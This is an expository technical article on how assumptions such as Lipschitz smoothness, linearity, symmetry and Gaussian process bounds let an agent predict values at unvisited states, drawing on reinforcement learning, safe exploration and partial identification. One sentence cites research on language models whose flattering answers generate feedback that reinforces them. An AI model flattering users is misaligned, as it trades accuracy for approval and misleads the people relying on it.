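# Structural assumptions that let visited states constrain predictions about unvisited states

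## What visited states can and cannot say about unvisited ones

A learning agent collects data only about situations it has been in, but to act well it often has to predict what would happen in situations it has never been in. The data alone do not determine those predictions, so the agent must also assume that the environment has some structure, such as that nearby situations give similar results or that a rule which held under one way of acting will hold under another. Researchers in reinforcement learning, statistics, control theory, econometrics and causal inference have developed such assumptions, mostly in separate vocabularies, and they disagree about which ones an agent is justified in making.

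### States, policies and the visited region

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from the rewards their actions bring. Its standard model is the Markov decision process. Jiang and Xie (2025) define it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R(s, a), and transition dynamics P(s′ | s, a), which give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For a robot, the state might be its position and speed, the actions its motor commands, and the policy the controller that picks those commands.

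*On-policy data* are the data that an agent's own policy generates. The agent's *visited region* is the set of states, or state-action pairs, on which it has data. An *off-path error* is the error of a prediction about states or actions that the agent's policy never reaches.

*Coverage* describes how well the data represent what some other policy would encounter. Jiang and Xie measure it by a ratio:

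C_π = max over (s, a) of d^π(s, a) / d^D(s, a)

Here d^π(s, a) is the share of its time that policy π would spend on the state-action pair (s, a), with later steps counting for less, and d^D(s, a) is that pair's share of the data. Suppose π would spend 20% of its time on a pair that makes up 2% of the data. The coefficient C_π is then at least 10. The error bound for π's value grows with the square root of C_π, so it is at least three times as loose as for a policy that matches the data. If the pair never occurs in the data, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no information about π's value.

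Collecting a wider range of data does not solve this in large problems. Jiang and Xie consider a decision tree in which each path is a separate policy. Whatever the data distribution, some policy has a coefficient of at least |A|^H, where |A| is the number of actions and H is the number of steps. With two actions and 20 steps, that is more than a million. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) makes a similar point about Go, where almost every state-action pair is reachable under some policy. Sampling all pairs evenly covers them, but the coefficient and the amount of data the agent needs then grow with the size of the state space.

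### Why a cautious policy hides its own errors

All this would matter less if agents sooner or later ran into their own mistakes. A cautious agent may never do so.

A *pessimistic agent* judges each policy by its worst outcome over the models it considers possible, which make up its *uncertainty set*. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) define an agent that starts with a prior belief over a countable collection of world-models, which they assume includes the true one, and updates that belief by Bayes' rule. At each step, the agent forms its uncertainty set by taking models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then follows the policy whose worst expected reward over that set is highest.

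Their safety proof relies on a false model. For any event E that has not yet happened, let μ_E be a model identical to the true environment μ until E happens, after which it predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, μ and μ_E assign the same probability to every observation, so Bayes' rule never changes the ratio between their weights. If the agent began with a weight of 0.10 on μ and 0.01 on μ_E, μ is still exactly ten times as probable as μ_E after a million steps without E. Even if every other model dropped out, μ would have about 91% of the weight and μ_E about 9%, so an agent with β = 0.95 would have to keep both. It would then avoid E, because in the worst case E ends all reward, and as long as E does not happen, μ_E is not ruled out.

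This is the purpose of Cohen and Hutter's design. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an unprecedented event, even one its designers could not have described. But the argument doesn't assume that E is bad, so μ_E would persist even if E were harmless or the best thing the agent could do. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the top models' predictions about the results of the agent's own policy all converge to the truth. The agent's predictions can therefore be perfect on-policy and seriously wrong off-path indefinitely. Only a mentor who sometimes acts in the agent's place could correct this error, by causing E, and the probability that the agent defers to the mentor goes to zero over time.

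Economists met the same phenomenon in games. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's choice is best given that player's beliefs, and the beliefs agree with everything the player's own choices let them observe. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, give an example with three options. A player can take a safe payment of slightly more than 1 (say 1.25), enter a low-stakes guessing game that pays 1 or 2, or enter a high-stakes one that pays 0 or 4. Against any mix of opponents, either heads or tails in the high-stakes game is worth at least 2 on average. A player who always takes the safe payment, however, never learns how opponents play, so every mix remains possible. The worst cases are 1 and 0, and 1.25 beats both. The player goes on taking 1.25 forever and never sees evidence against it. (The example rules out one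 escape. A player who chose heads or tails by tossing a coin would average 2 whatever the opponents did.)

Battigalli and colleagues derive a general result from such cases: the more averse players are to not knowing the right model, the more patterns of behaviour can be self-confirming. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, finds that this does not always hold when players also suspect that every model they can formulate is wrong. It does hold if those players observe their own payoffs and penalise departures from their models in a way that is consistent with what they can observe.

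A learner can fall into the trap without being cautious. If it chooses from a class of models that leaves out the truth, a condition called *misspecification*, it ends up with whichever models best fit the data its own policy generates. (The opposite condition, *realizability*, holds when the class contains the true function.) *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models that flatter their users. If a model cannot represent the difference between approval and accuracy, its flattering answers can produce feedback that supports the belief behind them. Deliberate experiment does not rule out the trap. *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases* (Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues, 2019) derives self-confirming actions as the end point of active experimentation by a sophisticated decision maker. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026)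 shows that even with infinite data, a misspecified learner's beliefs may settle on a wrong model, land at random on one of several self-confirming outcomes, or never settle.

### Structural assumptions, consistent sets and width

Statisticians describe this difficulty as a problem of identification. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, consider the average of an outcome Y at a given value x of some other variable. The distribution of the data determines that average only at values of x that can occur in the data. At other values, estimating it requires information from outside the data, however large the sample.

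That something is a *structural assumption*: a restriction on the possible environments that ties values in unvisited states to values in visited ones. Write F for the set of functions that satisfy the assumption. The *consistent set* contains every function in F that agrees with the data. The *width* at a point x is the gap between the highest and the lowest value that functions in the consistent set take there:

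w(x) = sup f(x) − inf f(x), over all f in the consistent set

This is the one-dimensional case of the definition in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014). Other fields use the same objects under other names. Formenti's version of the consistent set contains every conjecture about opponents that a player cannot distinguish from the truth using their feedback. The set ranges from the truth alone, when feedback reveals everything, to every conjecture, when it reveals nothing. Requiring exact agreement is too strict when data are noisy, so Jiang and Xie keep every function whose estimated error falls below a small threshold and call the result a version space.

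Comparing the width with and without an assumption measures how much the assumption contributes. The data are the same in both cases, so the difference is due to the assumption.

Width also limits what caution can cost. Jiang and Xie show this for an agent that chooses once among several options, has an interval for the reward R(a) of each, and picks the option â with the highest lower end R⁻(â). Let a* be the option that is truly best. Then

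R(a*) − R(â) ≤ R(a*) − R⁻(a*)

because R⁻(a*) is no higher than R⁻(â), which in turn is no higher than R(â). The loss is therefore never more than the width at the best option. If the best option lies in the visited region, that is a small number. If it lies outside, the bound is only as good as the structural assumption. The argument also requires each interval to contain the true reward, and a false assumption can break this while making the intervals look excellent. A width of zero is compatible with being completely wrong.

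### A running example

Suppose an agent observes a function f exactly on the interval from 0 to 1 and finds that f(x) = x throughout. It also knows that f(x) always lies between −10 and 10. What is f(2)?

With no further assumption, f(2) can be anything in that range, and the width is 20. Requiring f to be continuous does not help. Consider the family

f_c(x) = x + c · max(0, x − 1)

A function can equal x on the visited interval, bend at x = 1, and give f(2) = 2 + c for any c. Letting c run from −12 to 8 produces every value of f(2) from −10 to 10. Requiring f to be smooth does not narrow this range, because a function can have derivatives of every order, match the data perfectly up to x = 1, and still depart from the line afterwards. To narrow the range, an assumption has to limit *how much* f can bend or climb.

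If f is a straight line, f(x) = ax + b, then any two observations fix a = 1 and b = 0. The consistent set shrinks to a single function, and f(2) = 2 with width 0. If f instead has mirror symmetry about x = 1, so that f(1 + t) = f(1 − t), then f(2) = f(0) = 0, again with width 0. Both assumptions fit every observation, but their predictions contradict each other. These predictions correspond to the members of the family above with c = 0 and c = −2.

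The two assumptions also differ in how far their predictions extend. The linear assumption predicts f(3) = 3 and continues to give predictions up to x = 10, where the line reaches the known upper limit. The mirror assumption ties f(3) to f(−1), which the agent has not observed either, so the range of possible values at x = 3 is again 20 wide.

David Hume raised this problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), where he questioned inferences from the observed to the unobserved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* gives the *Treatise* as the original source of the debate. Nelson Goodman sharpened the problem with the invented word "grue". In the version in Broadview Press' *Sceptical Doubts and Puzzles* (2011), the word applies to green things before a set date, such as 1 January 2050, and to blue things from then on. Every emerald examined so far has been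 both green and grue, just as every observation on [0, 1] fits both the line and the mirror.

Function classes that look simple can leave much undetermined in the same way. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) discusses the *eluder dimension*, which limits how many times an agent can pick a new decision and still find a large width there. The eluder dimension is exponentially large even for a single ReLU neuron, a function of the form max(0, ·) like the one that produced the bend above.

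### The positions and what divides them

Pfister and Bühlmann sort assumptions into three groups: a fixed parametric form such as a line, a general property such as smoothness or periodicity, and an underlying mechanism, often a causal one. Six positions are worth distinguishing for an agent choosing where to go.

The most modest approach is to claim only bounds. The agent assumes a limit on how fast f can change, derives an interval for its value at each unvisited point, and acts on the interval's ends. A second approach uses such bounds to extend the visited region step by step. The agent certifies a neighbouring state as acceptable, goes there, measures, and repeats. If dynamics or values are assumed to be linear in known features, the data need to cover the directions in which those features vary but can miss most individual states. Under a low-rank assumption, a few hidden factors generate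 a large table of outcomes, so the agent can use combinations it has seen to fill in those it hasn't. Under a symmetry assumption, the agent can treat a state as visited if some transformation, such as a reflection, maps it onto a visited state. Causal invariance is the assumption that the mechanism producing each variable from its direct causes stays the same when the policy changes.

People who hold these positions disagree on three questions. One is whether an agent can learn the constants in an assumption from visited states. The slope of f is exactly 1 everywhere on [0, 1], but concluding that it never exceeds 1 elsewhere requires an assumption about the unvisited region. Pfister and Bühlmann's method relies on a similar assumption about that region, that the most extreme slopes (or higher derivatives) occur somewhere within the observed data.

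The agent can sometimes test the structure it assumes. If it had assumed that f repeats with period 1, the observations f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1 would have refuted that assumption. But it cannot use observations on [0, 1] to distinguish the line from the mirror.

The last is the consequence of a false assumption. Suppose that f is a reward, and that in each round the agent can either stay at x = 1 and collect 1 or move to x = 2. An agent that assumes the line expects to collect 2 at x = 2, so it will move. If the mirror is true, it collects 0 and learns that the line is false. It can then go back if the move is reversible, though it would have lost much more if f(2) had been −10. An agent that assumes the mirror expects 0 at x = 2, so it will stay. If the line is true, it forgoes 1 in every round, and no observation at x = 1 will contradict its assumption.

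## Smoothness used to put bounds on unvisited states

An agent that cannot tell the line from the mirror can make a weaker assumption that both satisfy and accept a range of values for f(2). Economists call this *partial identification*. Its defenders prefer an interval they can justify, even a wide one, to a single number that rests on an unjustified assumption.

### Bounds from the range of outcomes alone

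The weakest version assumes only that outcomes lie between known limits. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, sets it out for medical treatments. Suppose 70% of patients received a treatment and their outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.6. What would the average have been if everyone had received it? Nobody observed how the other 30% would have responded, but their average must lie between 0 and 1. The answer therefore lies between 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and 0.42 + 0.3 = 0.72. In general,

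E[y(t) | z = t] · P(z = t) ≤ E[y(t)] ≤ E[y(t) | z = t] · P(z = t) + P(z ≠ t)

where z is the treatment a patient received and y(t) is the outcome that patient would have under treatment t. The width is P(z ≠ t), the share of patients who did not receive t, and a larger sample of the same population does not reduce it. If outcomes have no upper or lower limit, the bound is infinitely wide.

A researcher could get a single number, 0.6, by assuming that the untreated patients would have done as well on average as the treated ones. That assumption is hard to believe if doctors gave the treatment to the patients they expected to benefit. Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility is that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. Manski calls exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions "incredible certitude", and calls one variety "wishful extrapolation".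 Manski attributes their popularity to incentives, since both scientists and the public reward definite answers.

Assumptions of intermediate strength can narrow the interval a lot. In one of Manski's examples, the data on three clinicians' patients give three intervals for the probability of survival: 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. If the three groups of patients would respond alike, the probability must lie in all three intervals, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. The third interval sets the lower bound and the second sets the upper bound, so the first doesn't affect the result, even though it is the narrowest.

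The usual complaint is that such intervals are too wide to use. The statistician William Cochran helped to propose worst-case calculations for survey nonresponse in 1954, but by 1977 he considered the resulting figures too large to be useful. Many scientists prefer to pick the simplest hypothesis that fits. Manski replies that the economist Milton Friedman, who recommended this, admitted that the choice was partly arbitrary and never explained why scientists should choose only one hypothesis. Researchers who disagree about the stronger assumptions can still agree on the wide interval. This is a good answer to someone who wants to choose a single hypothesis, but it doesn't much help an agent at x = 1 in the running example, whose interval for f(2) is [−10, 10].

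### The Lipschitz bound

The agent can narrow that interval by limiting how fast f changes. A function is *Lipschitz* with constant L if its values at two points never differ by more than L times the distance d between them:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

Let x be unvisited and x′ visited. The agent knows f(x′), so f(x) can be at most L · d(x, x′) above or below it. Every visited point xᵢ gives an interval of this kind. As with the three clinicians, the true value must lie in all of them:

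max [f(xᵢ) − L · d(x, xᵢ)] ≤ f(x) ≤ min [f(xᵢ) + L · d(x, xᵢ)]

In the running example with L = 2, the visited point x = 1 limits f(2) to 1 ± 2, or [−1, 3]. The other visited points are farther away and give wider intervals that contain this one (x = 0 gives [−4, 4]). The width has fallen from 20 to 4, and the interval still includes both the line's value of 2 and the mirror's value of 0. No narrower interval would be valid, because a function can follow the data up to x = 1 and then rise or fall with slope 2.

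With L = 1 the interval is [0, 2], and the two rival answers are its endpoints. An L below 1 contradicts the data, since f rises by 1 between x = 0 and x = 1. The bound loosens with distance from the visited states. With L = 2, it is [−3, 5] at x = 3, and from x = 6.5 on it is no tighter than the known limits of −10 and 10.

Smoothness can be measured in many ways, and the advantage of using slope is that people can judge whether a value is plausible much more easily than they can for a second derivative. Kwon and Kwon (2020), in *Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs under Monotonicity*, give an election example in which the outcome is a party's margin of victory and the predictor is its margin at the previous election. A slope of 50 would mean that an extra 0.1 points last time predicts an extra 5 points this time, which is absurd. A limit of 0.5 on the slope might strike a policymaker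 as too restrictive.

A Lipschitz assumption with a fixed constant is not weaker than linearity, because a line with slope 5 violates L = 2. Kwon and Kwon acknowledge that intervals like theirs can miss the truth when the function is close to a line steeper than the chosen constant. Manski's law ranks two assumptions only when one is stronger than the other, so it doesn't determine whether linearity or the Lipschitz assumption is more credible.

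Knowing the direction of an effect can provide one of the two bounds without the constant L. If f never decreases, then f(2) is at least f(1) = 1 whatever L is. Adding L = 2 limits f(2) to [1, 3], which excludes the mirror. Kwon and Kwon use the same idea to build one-sided confidence intervals valid for every increasing function, so the researcher need not supply a constant.

### Acting on an interval

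If f is a reward and L = 2, a pessimistic agent choosing between x = 1, where the reward is 1, and x = 2, where it could be as low as −1, stays at x = 1.

A pessimistic agent, which compares one-off rewards by their worst cases, would stay for any value of L, so narrowing the interval does not get it out of the self-confirming trap. The lower bound at an unvisited state is some visited value minus L times a positive distance, so it is always below the best value the agent has already seen. The agent can conclude from smoothness that an unvisited state is acceptable, but never that it is better than the best state it knows.

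Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, recommends a different decision rule, *minimax regret*, which minimizes the largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight. Suppose 100 robots are at x = 1. Each robot that stays loses 2 if f(2) turns out to be 3, and each robot that moves loses 2 if it turns out to be −1. Sending 50 robots limits the average loss to 1, while sending all or none risks an average loss of 2. Without the smoothness assumption, when f(2) is known only to lie between −10 and 10, the rule would send 45 robots, and the average loss could reach 4.95. The assumption hardly changes the decision here, but it cuts the largest possible average loss by about 80%.

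The robots that move also observe f(2), so the next group can use that value when choosing. Manski calls this adaptive diversification and proposes it for public health systems, where successive groups of patients receive a mixture of treatments. A clinician with one patient can't split the decision, but may still have reason to leave the visited region. Manski assumes that a drug's benefits and side effects both increase with dose, and derives bounds for doses that no trial has tested. Under minimax regret, the clinician sometimes chooses one of those doses.

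### Bounding the value of a whole policy

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, apply the Lipschitz bound to *off-policy evaluation*, which means estimating how well one policy would do from data that another policy generated. They divide the new policy's value into two parts. One comes from situations where the old policy sometimes took the action in question, and they estimate it by reweighting the data. The other comes from situations where the old policy never took that action. For this part they compute a lower end,

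(1/n) · Σᵢ π(Xᵢ) · maxⱼ [μ̂(Xⱼ) − L · d(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)]

and an upper end in the same way. Here i runs over people for whom the old policy never took the action and j over people for whom it sometimes did. X is a person's recorded characteristics, π(Xᵢ) is the probability that the new policy takes the action, and μ̂ is the average outcome estimated from the data. The Lipschitz assumption applies to the average outcome because two nearly identical people can respond differently by chance.

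Khan and colleagues prove that this formula gives the exact solution even though it leaves out the Lipschitz constraints between unvisited points. There are on the order of n² such constraints, and a general solver might need on the order of n⁵ operations to handle them, while the formula needs about n². For example, take L = 1 and a visited point A with value 10. Unvisited points B and C lie at distances 3 and 4 from A, and 2 from each other. From A alone, B is at least 7 and C is at least 6. If B takes its lowest value, 7, then C must be at least 5, which is weaker than the existing bound of 6. A detour through B is never shorter than the direct route from A to C, so it never gives a tighter bound. With enough data, the formula converges to the tightest bounds the assumption permits.

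The same simplification works if the researcher assumes only that the average outcome rises along some ordering, such as a medical risk score. It fails when this assumption is combined with smoothness, because a bound on one unvisited state can then tighten the bound on another. Suppose f increases in both coordinates, L = 1, and the agent has visited only the point (0, 0), where f is 10. The unvisited point (4, −3) is 5 away, so smoothness alone implies that f is at least 5 there. But f is at least 10 at (4, 0), which is also unvisited, because f increases in the first coordinate. Since (4, 0) is only 3 away from (4, −3), f must be at least 7 at (4, −3).

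### Two trials of the method

Khan and colleagues tested the bounds on a standard yeast dataset with eight characteristics per observation, each scaled between 0 and 1, and four classes to predict. An action was a guess at the class, and a correct guess earned 1. The policy under evaluation guessed at random with probabilities from a fitted model. The policy that generated the data was the same, except that it never made guesses whose probability was below 5%. They resampled the data 10,000 times at each sample size and checked each time whether the fitted average-outcome function satisfied the assumed L in the visited region, and whether the interval contained the true value, give or take 0.01. If the function failed the first check, no interval existed and the run counted as a miss.

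| Assumed L | Fitted function satisfies L, n = 1,000 | Same, n = 10,000 | Interval contains true value, n = 1,000 | Same, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.5% | 0% | 40.8% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 10.6% | 59.7% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 64.6% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 70.6% | 98.4% |
| No limit (Manski) | 100% | 100% | 75.0% | 99.2% |

No run violated L = 2 with 4,000 observations, but nearly nine in ten did with 10,000. This is evidence about the fitted function rather than the true one. The fitting method penalises steep functions, and that penalty has less effect as the sample grows, which may explain some of the change. Still, the increase is a concern for anyone who treats a constant as safe because the data have not yet contradicted it.

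The remaining constants are not very informative either. With L = 5, two observations that differ by 0.2 in a single characteristic can have average outcomes of 0 and 1, so neither average limits the other. With L = 3, this happens at a difference of one third.

The other trial, which did better, used one hour of visits to Yahoo's front page in May 2009, when the site showed articles at random and recorded clicks. Khan and colleagues considered policies with a threshold T: users who score above T on one characteristic see any article, and the rest see only articles from a promising subset. They kept only the 10,086 visits that a policy with T = 0.5 would have generated and tried to evaluate policies with lower thresholds, which show some users articles they never saw in the remaining data. Because the site had chosen articles at random, the researchers could also estimate each policy's click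 rate directly from the original data and compare the results.

The fitted model alone overestimated the click rates. With L = 1, the Lipschitz intervals were 73.5% narrower than Manski's at T = 0.25 and 91.5% narrower at T = 0.4, where fewer visits lacked data. At the larger values of L, they consistently overlapped the 95% confidence interval from the random data. The overlap was sometimes small, and it does not show that the intervals contained the true click rates. Khan and colleagues attribute the small overlaps to sampling error in the part of the estimate that doesn't depend on smoothness, because Manski's intervals had the same problem.

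They advise against committing to one value of L in advance. A site that wants a click rate of at least 4.5% from the policy with T = 0.3 can work out that this is guaranteed if L is at most 0.5, and then judge whether L is plausibly that small. Slopes in the visited region can help rule out values of L that are too low, but they can't confirm that a value holds in the unvisited region.

They also compared their intervals with those of Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, who had used a similar bound to study pretrial risk assessment. On a simplified version of the yeast data, the older intervals were 43% to 58% wider.

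### Many steps

Both trials concern single decisions. When an agent acts repeatedly, its prediction errors also carry forward, because it predicts the result of each later action from the state it predicted the previous action would lead to.

Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues, in *A Cautious Approach to Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, bound the total reward of a sequence of actions in a deterministic environment. Their agent has a set of recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. It knows one Lipschitz constant for the reward, L_ρ, and another for the dynamics, L_f. To evaluate a sequence of T actions, it strings together recorded transitions that use those actions. The pieces need not join up, since one may end at a point near where the next begins, and the agent subtracts a penalty for each gap:

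total reward ≥ Σₜ [rₜ − L_(T−t) · gapₜ], where L_N = L_ρ · (1 + L_f + L_f² + … + L_f^(N−1))

Here rₜ is the recorded reward at step t, counting from 0, and T − t is the number of steps left.

The powers of L_f arise because an error carries forward from step to step. With one step left, an error of size δ changes the reward by at most L_ρ · δ. With two steps left, the same error also shifts the next state by up to L_f · δ, which changes the second reward by up to L_ρ · L_f · δ. Each extra step adds a term with one more factor of L_f.

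Over ten steps, the sum of powers is about 6.5 if L_f = 0.9, exactly 10 if L_f = 1, and about 113 if L_f = 1.5. Over twenty steps, the sums are about 8.8, 20 and 6,650. With L_ρ = 1, a gap of 0.1 at the start of a ten-step plan loosens the bound by about 0.65 when the dynamics pull states together (L_f = 0.9) and by about 11.3 when the dynamics drive states apart (L_f = 1.5). If the data happen to contain pieces that join up from the agent's starting state with only small gaps, the guarantee can be good over a long horizon, even if the data leave most of the state space empty.

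Fonteneau and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a high-reward area on the far side of a puddle with very negative rewards. When the data covered the whole plane, both their algorithm and fitted Q iteration, a standard one, steered the robot around the puddle. The researchers then deleted the transitions from the puddle. Fitted Q iteration extrapolated from the surrounding area and sent the robot straight through. Their own algorithm still steered around the puddle, because it used the worst case that its constants permitted.

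The guarantee that came with this good decision was useful for ranking plans but almost meaningless as a forecast. Fonteneau and colleagues call the bound "rather conservative", but their settings imply that it was much looser than that. They used L_ρ ≈ 1.37 million, L_f = 1 and 25 steps, and the robot started about 0.017 from the nearest recorded state. The penalty for that first gap alone is about 600,000, while the reward in any state is at most about 32.

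Part of the slack comes from the stitching. In *Min Max Generalization for Two-stage Deterministic Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, Fonteneau, Ernst and colleagues (2012) proved that it is NP-hard, even for two steps, to find the exact worst case over every environment that fits the data and the constants, so nobody knows an efficient general method. Khan and colleagues' shortcut does not carry over, because after the first step the agent is uncertain about both its state and the reward. The 2012 paper offers two approximations that are at least as tight as the stitched bound. In *Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning based on the Synthesis of Artificial Trajectories*, Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues (2013) develop the stitched sequences into an alternative to fitting a function.

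Another approach is to assume that errors grow slowly enough for discounting to offset the growth. One error bound in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) requires the Lipschitz constant of the learned dynamics to be below 2 − γ, where the discount factor γ multiplies the weight of each successive step. With γ = 0.99, the constant must be below 1.01. An error can then grow by almost 1% per step, but its weight shrinks by 1%, so its weighted effect does not grow. Unstable systems don't satisfy this condition, and for them smoothness alone gives tight long-range bounds only when the gaps between visited and unvisited states are small.

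### Dimension and the choice of distance

A Lipschitz bound is narrow only near visited states, and the number of visited states needed to have one near every state grows exponentially with the number of variables. Suppose each variable runs from 0 to 1, and every state must lie within 0.1 of a visited one in every variable. This requires 5 visited states with one variable, 25 with two, and 5⁸ = 390,625 with eight.

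Noise also causes error in the estimated ends of the interval. Khan and colleagues prove that with d variables and n observations, no method can guarantee that the mean squared error in an estimated end shrinks faster than n^(−2/(d+2)). At that rate, halving the typical error takes 2^(d+2) times as much data, which is 8 times for one variable and 1,024 times for the eight in the yeast data. Manski's bounds need only 4 times as much in either case, because they don't require estimating the function at particular points.

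All of these numbers depend on how the agent measures distance, which the data do not determine. If a state consists of a position and a temperature, someone has to decide how many degrees count as much as a metre. Kwon and Kwon suggest giving each variable s its own maximum slope Cₛ and defining the distance as the sum of Cₛ · |xₛ − x′ₛ|. The constant L is then 1, and the judgement lies in choosing the weights. For categories, such as which of several products a customer bought, Khan and colleagues warn that a simple count of mismatches may require a large L, because average outcomes can differ sharply between categories. Ordinary distance can mislead even for positions in space, because a robot may need a long detour to get between two spots that are centimetres apart on opposite sides of a wall.

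In the running example, the choice of distance can determine the prediction for f(2). Suppose the agent compares points by how far each lies from x = 1, so that d(x, x′) is the difference between |x − 1| and |x′ − 1|. The observations still satisfy L = 1, but the distance between 0 and 2 is now zero. The Lipschitz bound therefore gives f(2) = f(0) = 0 with width 0 for any L, which is the same prediction that the mirror symmetry gives.

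## Smoothness used to extend the visited region step by step

A limit on how fast f changes gives only wide intervals for distant states, but an agent that can move doesn't have to predict those states from where it stands. Researchers in *safe exploration*, the study of how to learn by trial without entering unacceptable states, use smoothness only to certify the next small step. The agent takes the step, measures the value there, and uses the measurement to certify another. Each prediction therefore extends only a short distance from a state the agent has already measured.

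### The running example in steps

Suppose f(x) must never fall below a safety threshold of 0, and L = 2. The agent knows that f(1) = 1. At a distance d from x = 1 the value is at least 1 − 2d, so every point up to x = 1.5 is safe. The agent cannot go straight to x = 2, where f could be as low as −1. In general, from a visited point x it can certify points up to a distance of

(f(x) − h) / L

where h is the threshold.

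At x = 1.5 the line predicts 1.5 and the mirror predicts 0.5, so a measurement there refutes at least one of them. The measurement also determines how far the agent can go next. If the line is true, the agent can move 0.75 further to x = 2.25, and then to 3.375. Each step multiplies x by 1.5, and the fifth step reaches about 7.6. If the mirror is true, the agent can move only 0.25 further to x = 1.75, and then to 1.875. Each step halves the remaining distance to x = 2, where f reaches 0, so the agent never passes 2.

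The measurement f(1.5) = 1.5 distinguishes the two hypotheses, which the data on [0, 1] could not do, and the agent made it without risking a value below 0. The agent has not confirmed the whole line, since f could bend at x = 1.5 just as it could have bent at x = 1. It no longer needs to, because the measurement raises the lower bound on f(2) from −1 to 0.5, so the agent can safely measure f(2) next.

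The method requires a margin above the threshold. At x = 0 the value is exactly 0, so the agent can't move left at all.

### Gaussian process intervals

Real measurements are noisy, so the agent needs an interval for f even at points it has visited. Most safe-exploration methods get one from *Gaussian process regression*. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. Its kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at two points. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

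k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

where the length scale ℓ sets how far the influence of a measurement extends. After the agent has collected a list of measurements y, the distribution at a point x has the mean and variance

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λ²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here k(x) lists the covariances between x and the visited points, K holds the covariances among the visited points, I is the identity matrix, and λ² is the model's noise variance. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The standard deviation σ(x) depends on where the agent measured but not on the values it measured. The agent's interval is μ(x) ± β · σ(x).

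The multiplier β has to reflect the fact that f is one fixed function and not a random draw. The interval should hold for every function in some class, and the usual class contains the functions whose *RKHS norm* is at most B. (RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the space of functions that a kernel defines.) *Informative Path Planning with Gaussian Processes* (2026) explains the norm by splitting a function into components, from slowly to rapidly varying:

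‖f‖² = Σⱼ wⱼ² / vⱼ

where wⱼ is the size of component j and vⱼ is the weight the kernel gives it. Rapidly varying components get small weights. One with a weight of 0.01 adds 100 times as much to the squared norm as an equally large one with a weight of 1, so a function with a small norm can't wiggle much.

*Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (Lahr, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) connects the intervals to the consistent set, which contains all functions that fit the data and satisfy a norm bound B. It proves that the highest and lowest values of these functions at each point are the mean plus or minus a multiple β of the standard deviation, given the right noise setting for that point. Without noise, β = √(B² − N²), where N is the smallest norm of any function that fits the data. For example, if the agent has made a single exact measurement, f(1) = 1, and uses ℓ =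 1 and B = 2, then N = 1 and β = √3, or about 1.73.

| x | Mean | Standard deviation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.07 to 1.70 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.80 | −0.77 to 1.98 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1.00 | −1.72 to 1.74 |

The agent can certify x = 1.5 but not x = 2, which is similar to the result with L = 2. At x = 4 the measurement has almost no influence.

Assuming a bounded norm under the squared exponential kernel also assumes that the function is infinitely smooth. The mirror has a corner at x = 1, so an agent with this kernel would have ruled it out before taking a step. The agent would need a kernel that permits rougher functions to keep both hypotheses open.

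With noise, a standard multiplier, which Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026) analyse in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, is

β = B + (R/λ) · √(2 log(1/δ) + γₙ)

R measures the size of the noise, and δ is the probability that the interval fails somewhere. The *information gain* γₙ measures how much n well-placed measurements could reveal about functions of this kind, and is larger for kernels that permit rougher functions. With B = 2, R = λ, δ = 0.01 and γₙ = 10, β is about 6.4.

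The term γₙ widens the intervals to allow for an agent that picks each measurement point in light of earlier results. If the agent had fixed all its points in advance, β would need to grow only logarithmically with n for suitable kernels. Hu and Simchi-Levi prove that the extra width is unavoidable for some kernels, although researchers had hoped to show that it was an artefact of the proofs. They construct a two-dimensional example in which γₙ grows as a power of n and a particular way of choosing points produces errors that large. The question is still open for the squared exponential kernel and the popular Matérn family.

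### SafeOpt

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, built these intervals into an algorithm called SafeOpt. One of their applications was choosing patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad pattern can be painful. The agent has a finite set of options, each of which returns a noisy value, and wants the best one without ever trying an option whose true value is below h. It proceeds as follows:

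1. Start with a seed set of options known to be safe.
2. Compute the interval for each option and intersect it with that option's earlier intervals, so that it never widens. Let l(x) and u(x) be its lower and upper ends.
3. Add to the safe set every option x′ for which some option x already in the set satisfies l(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.
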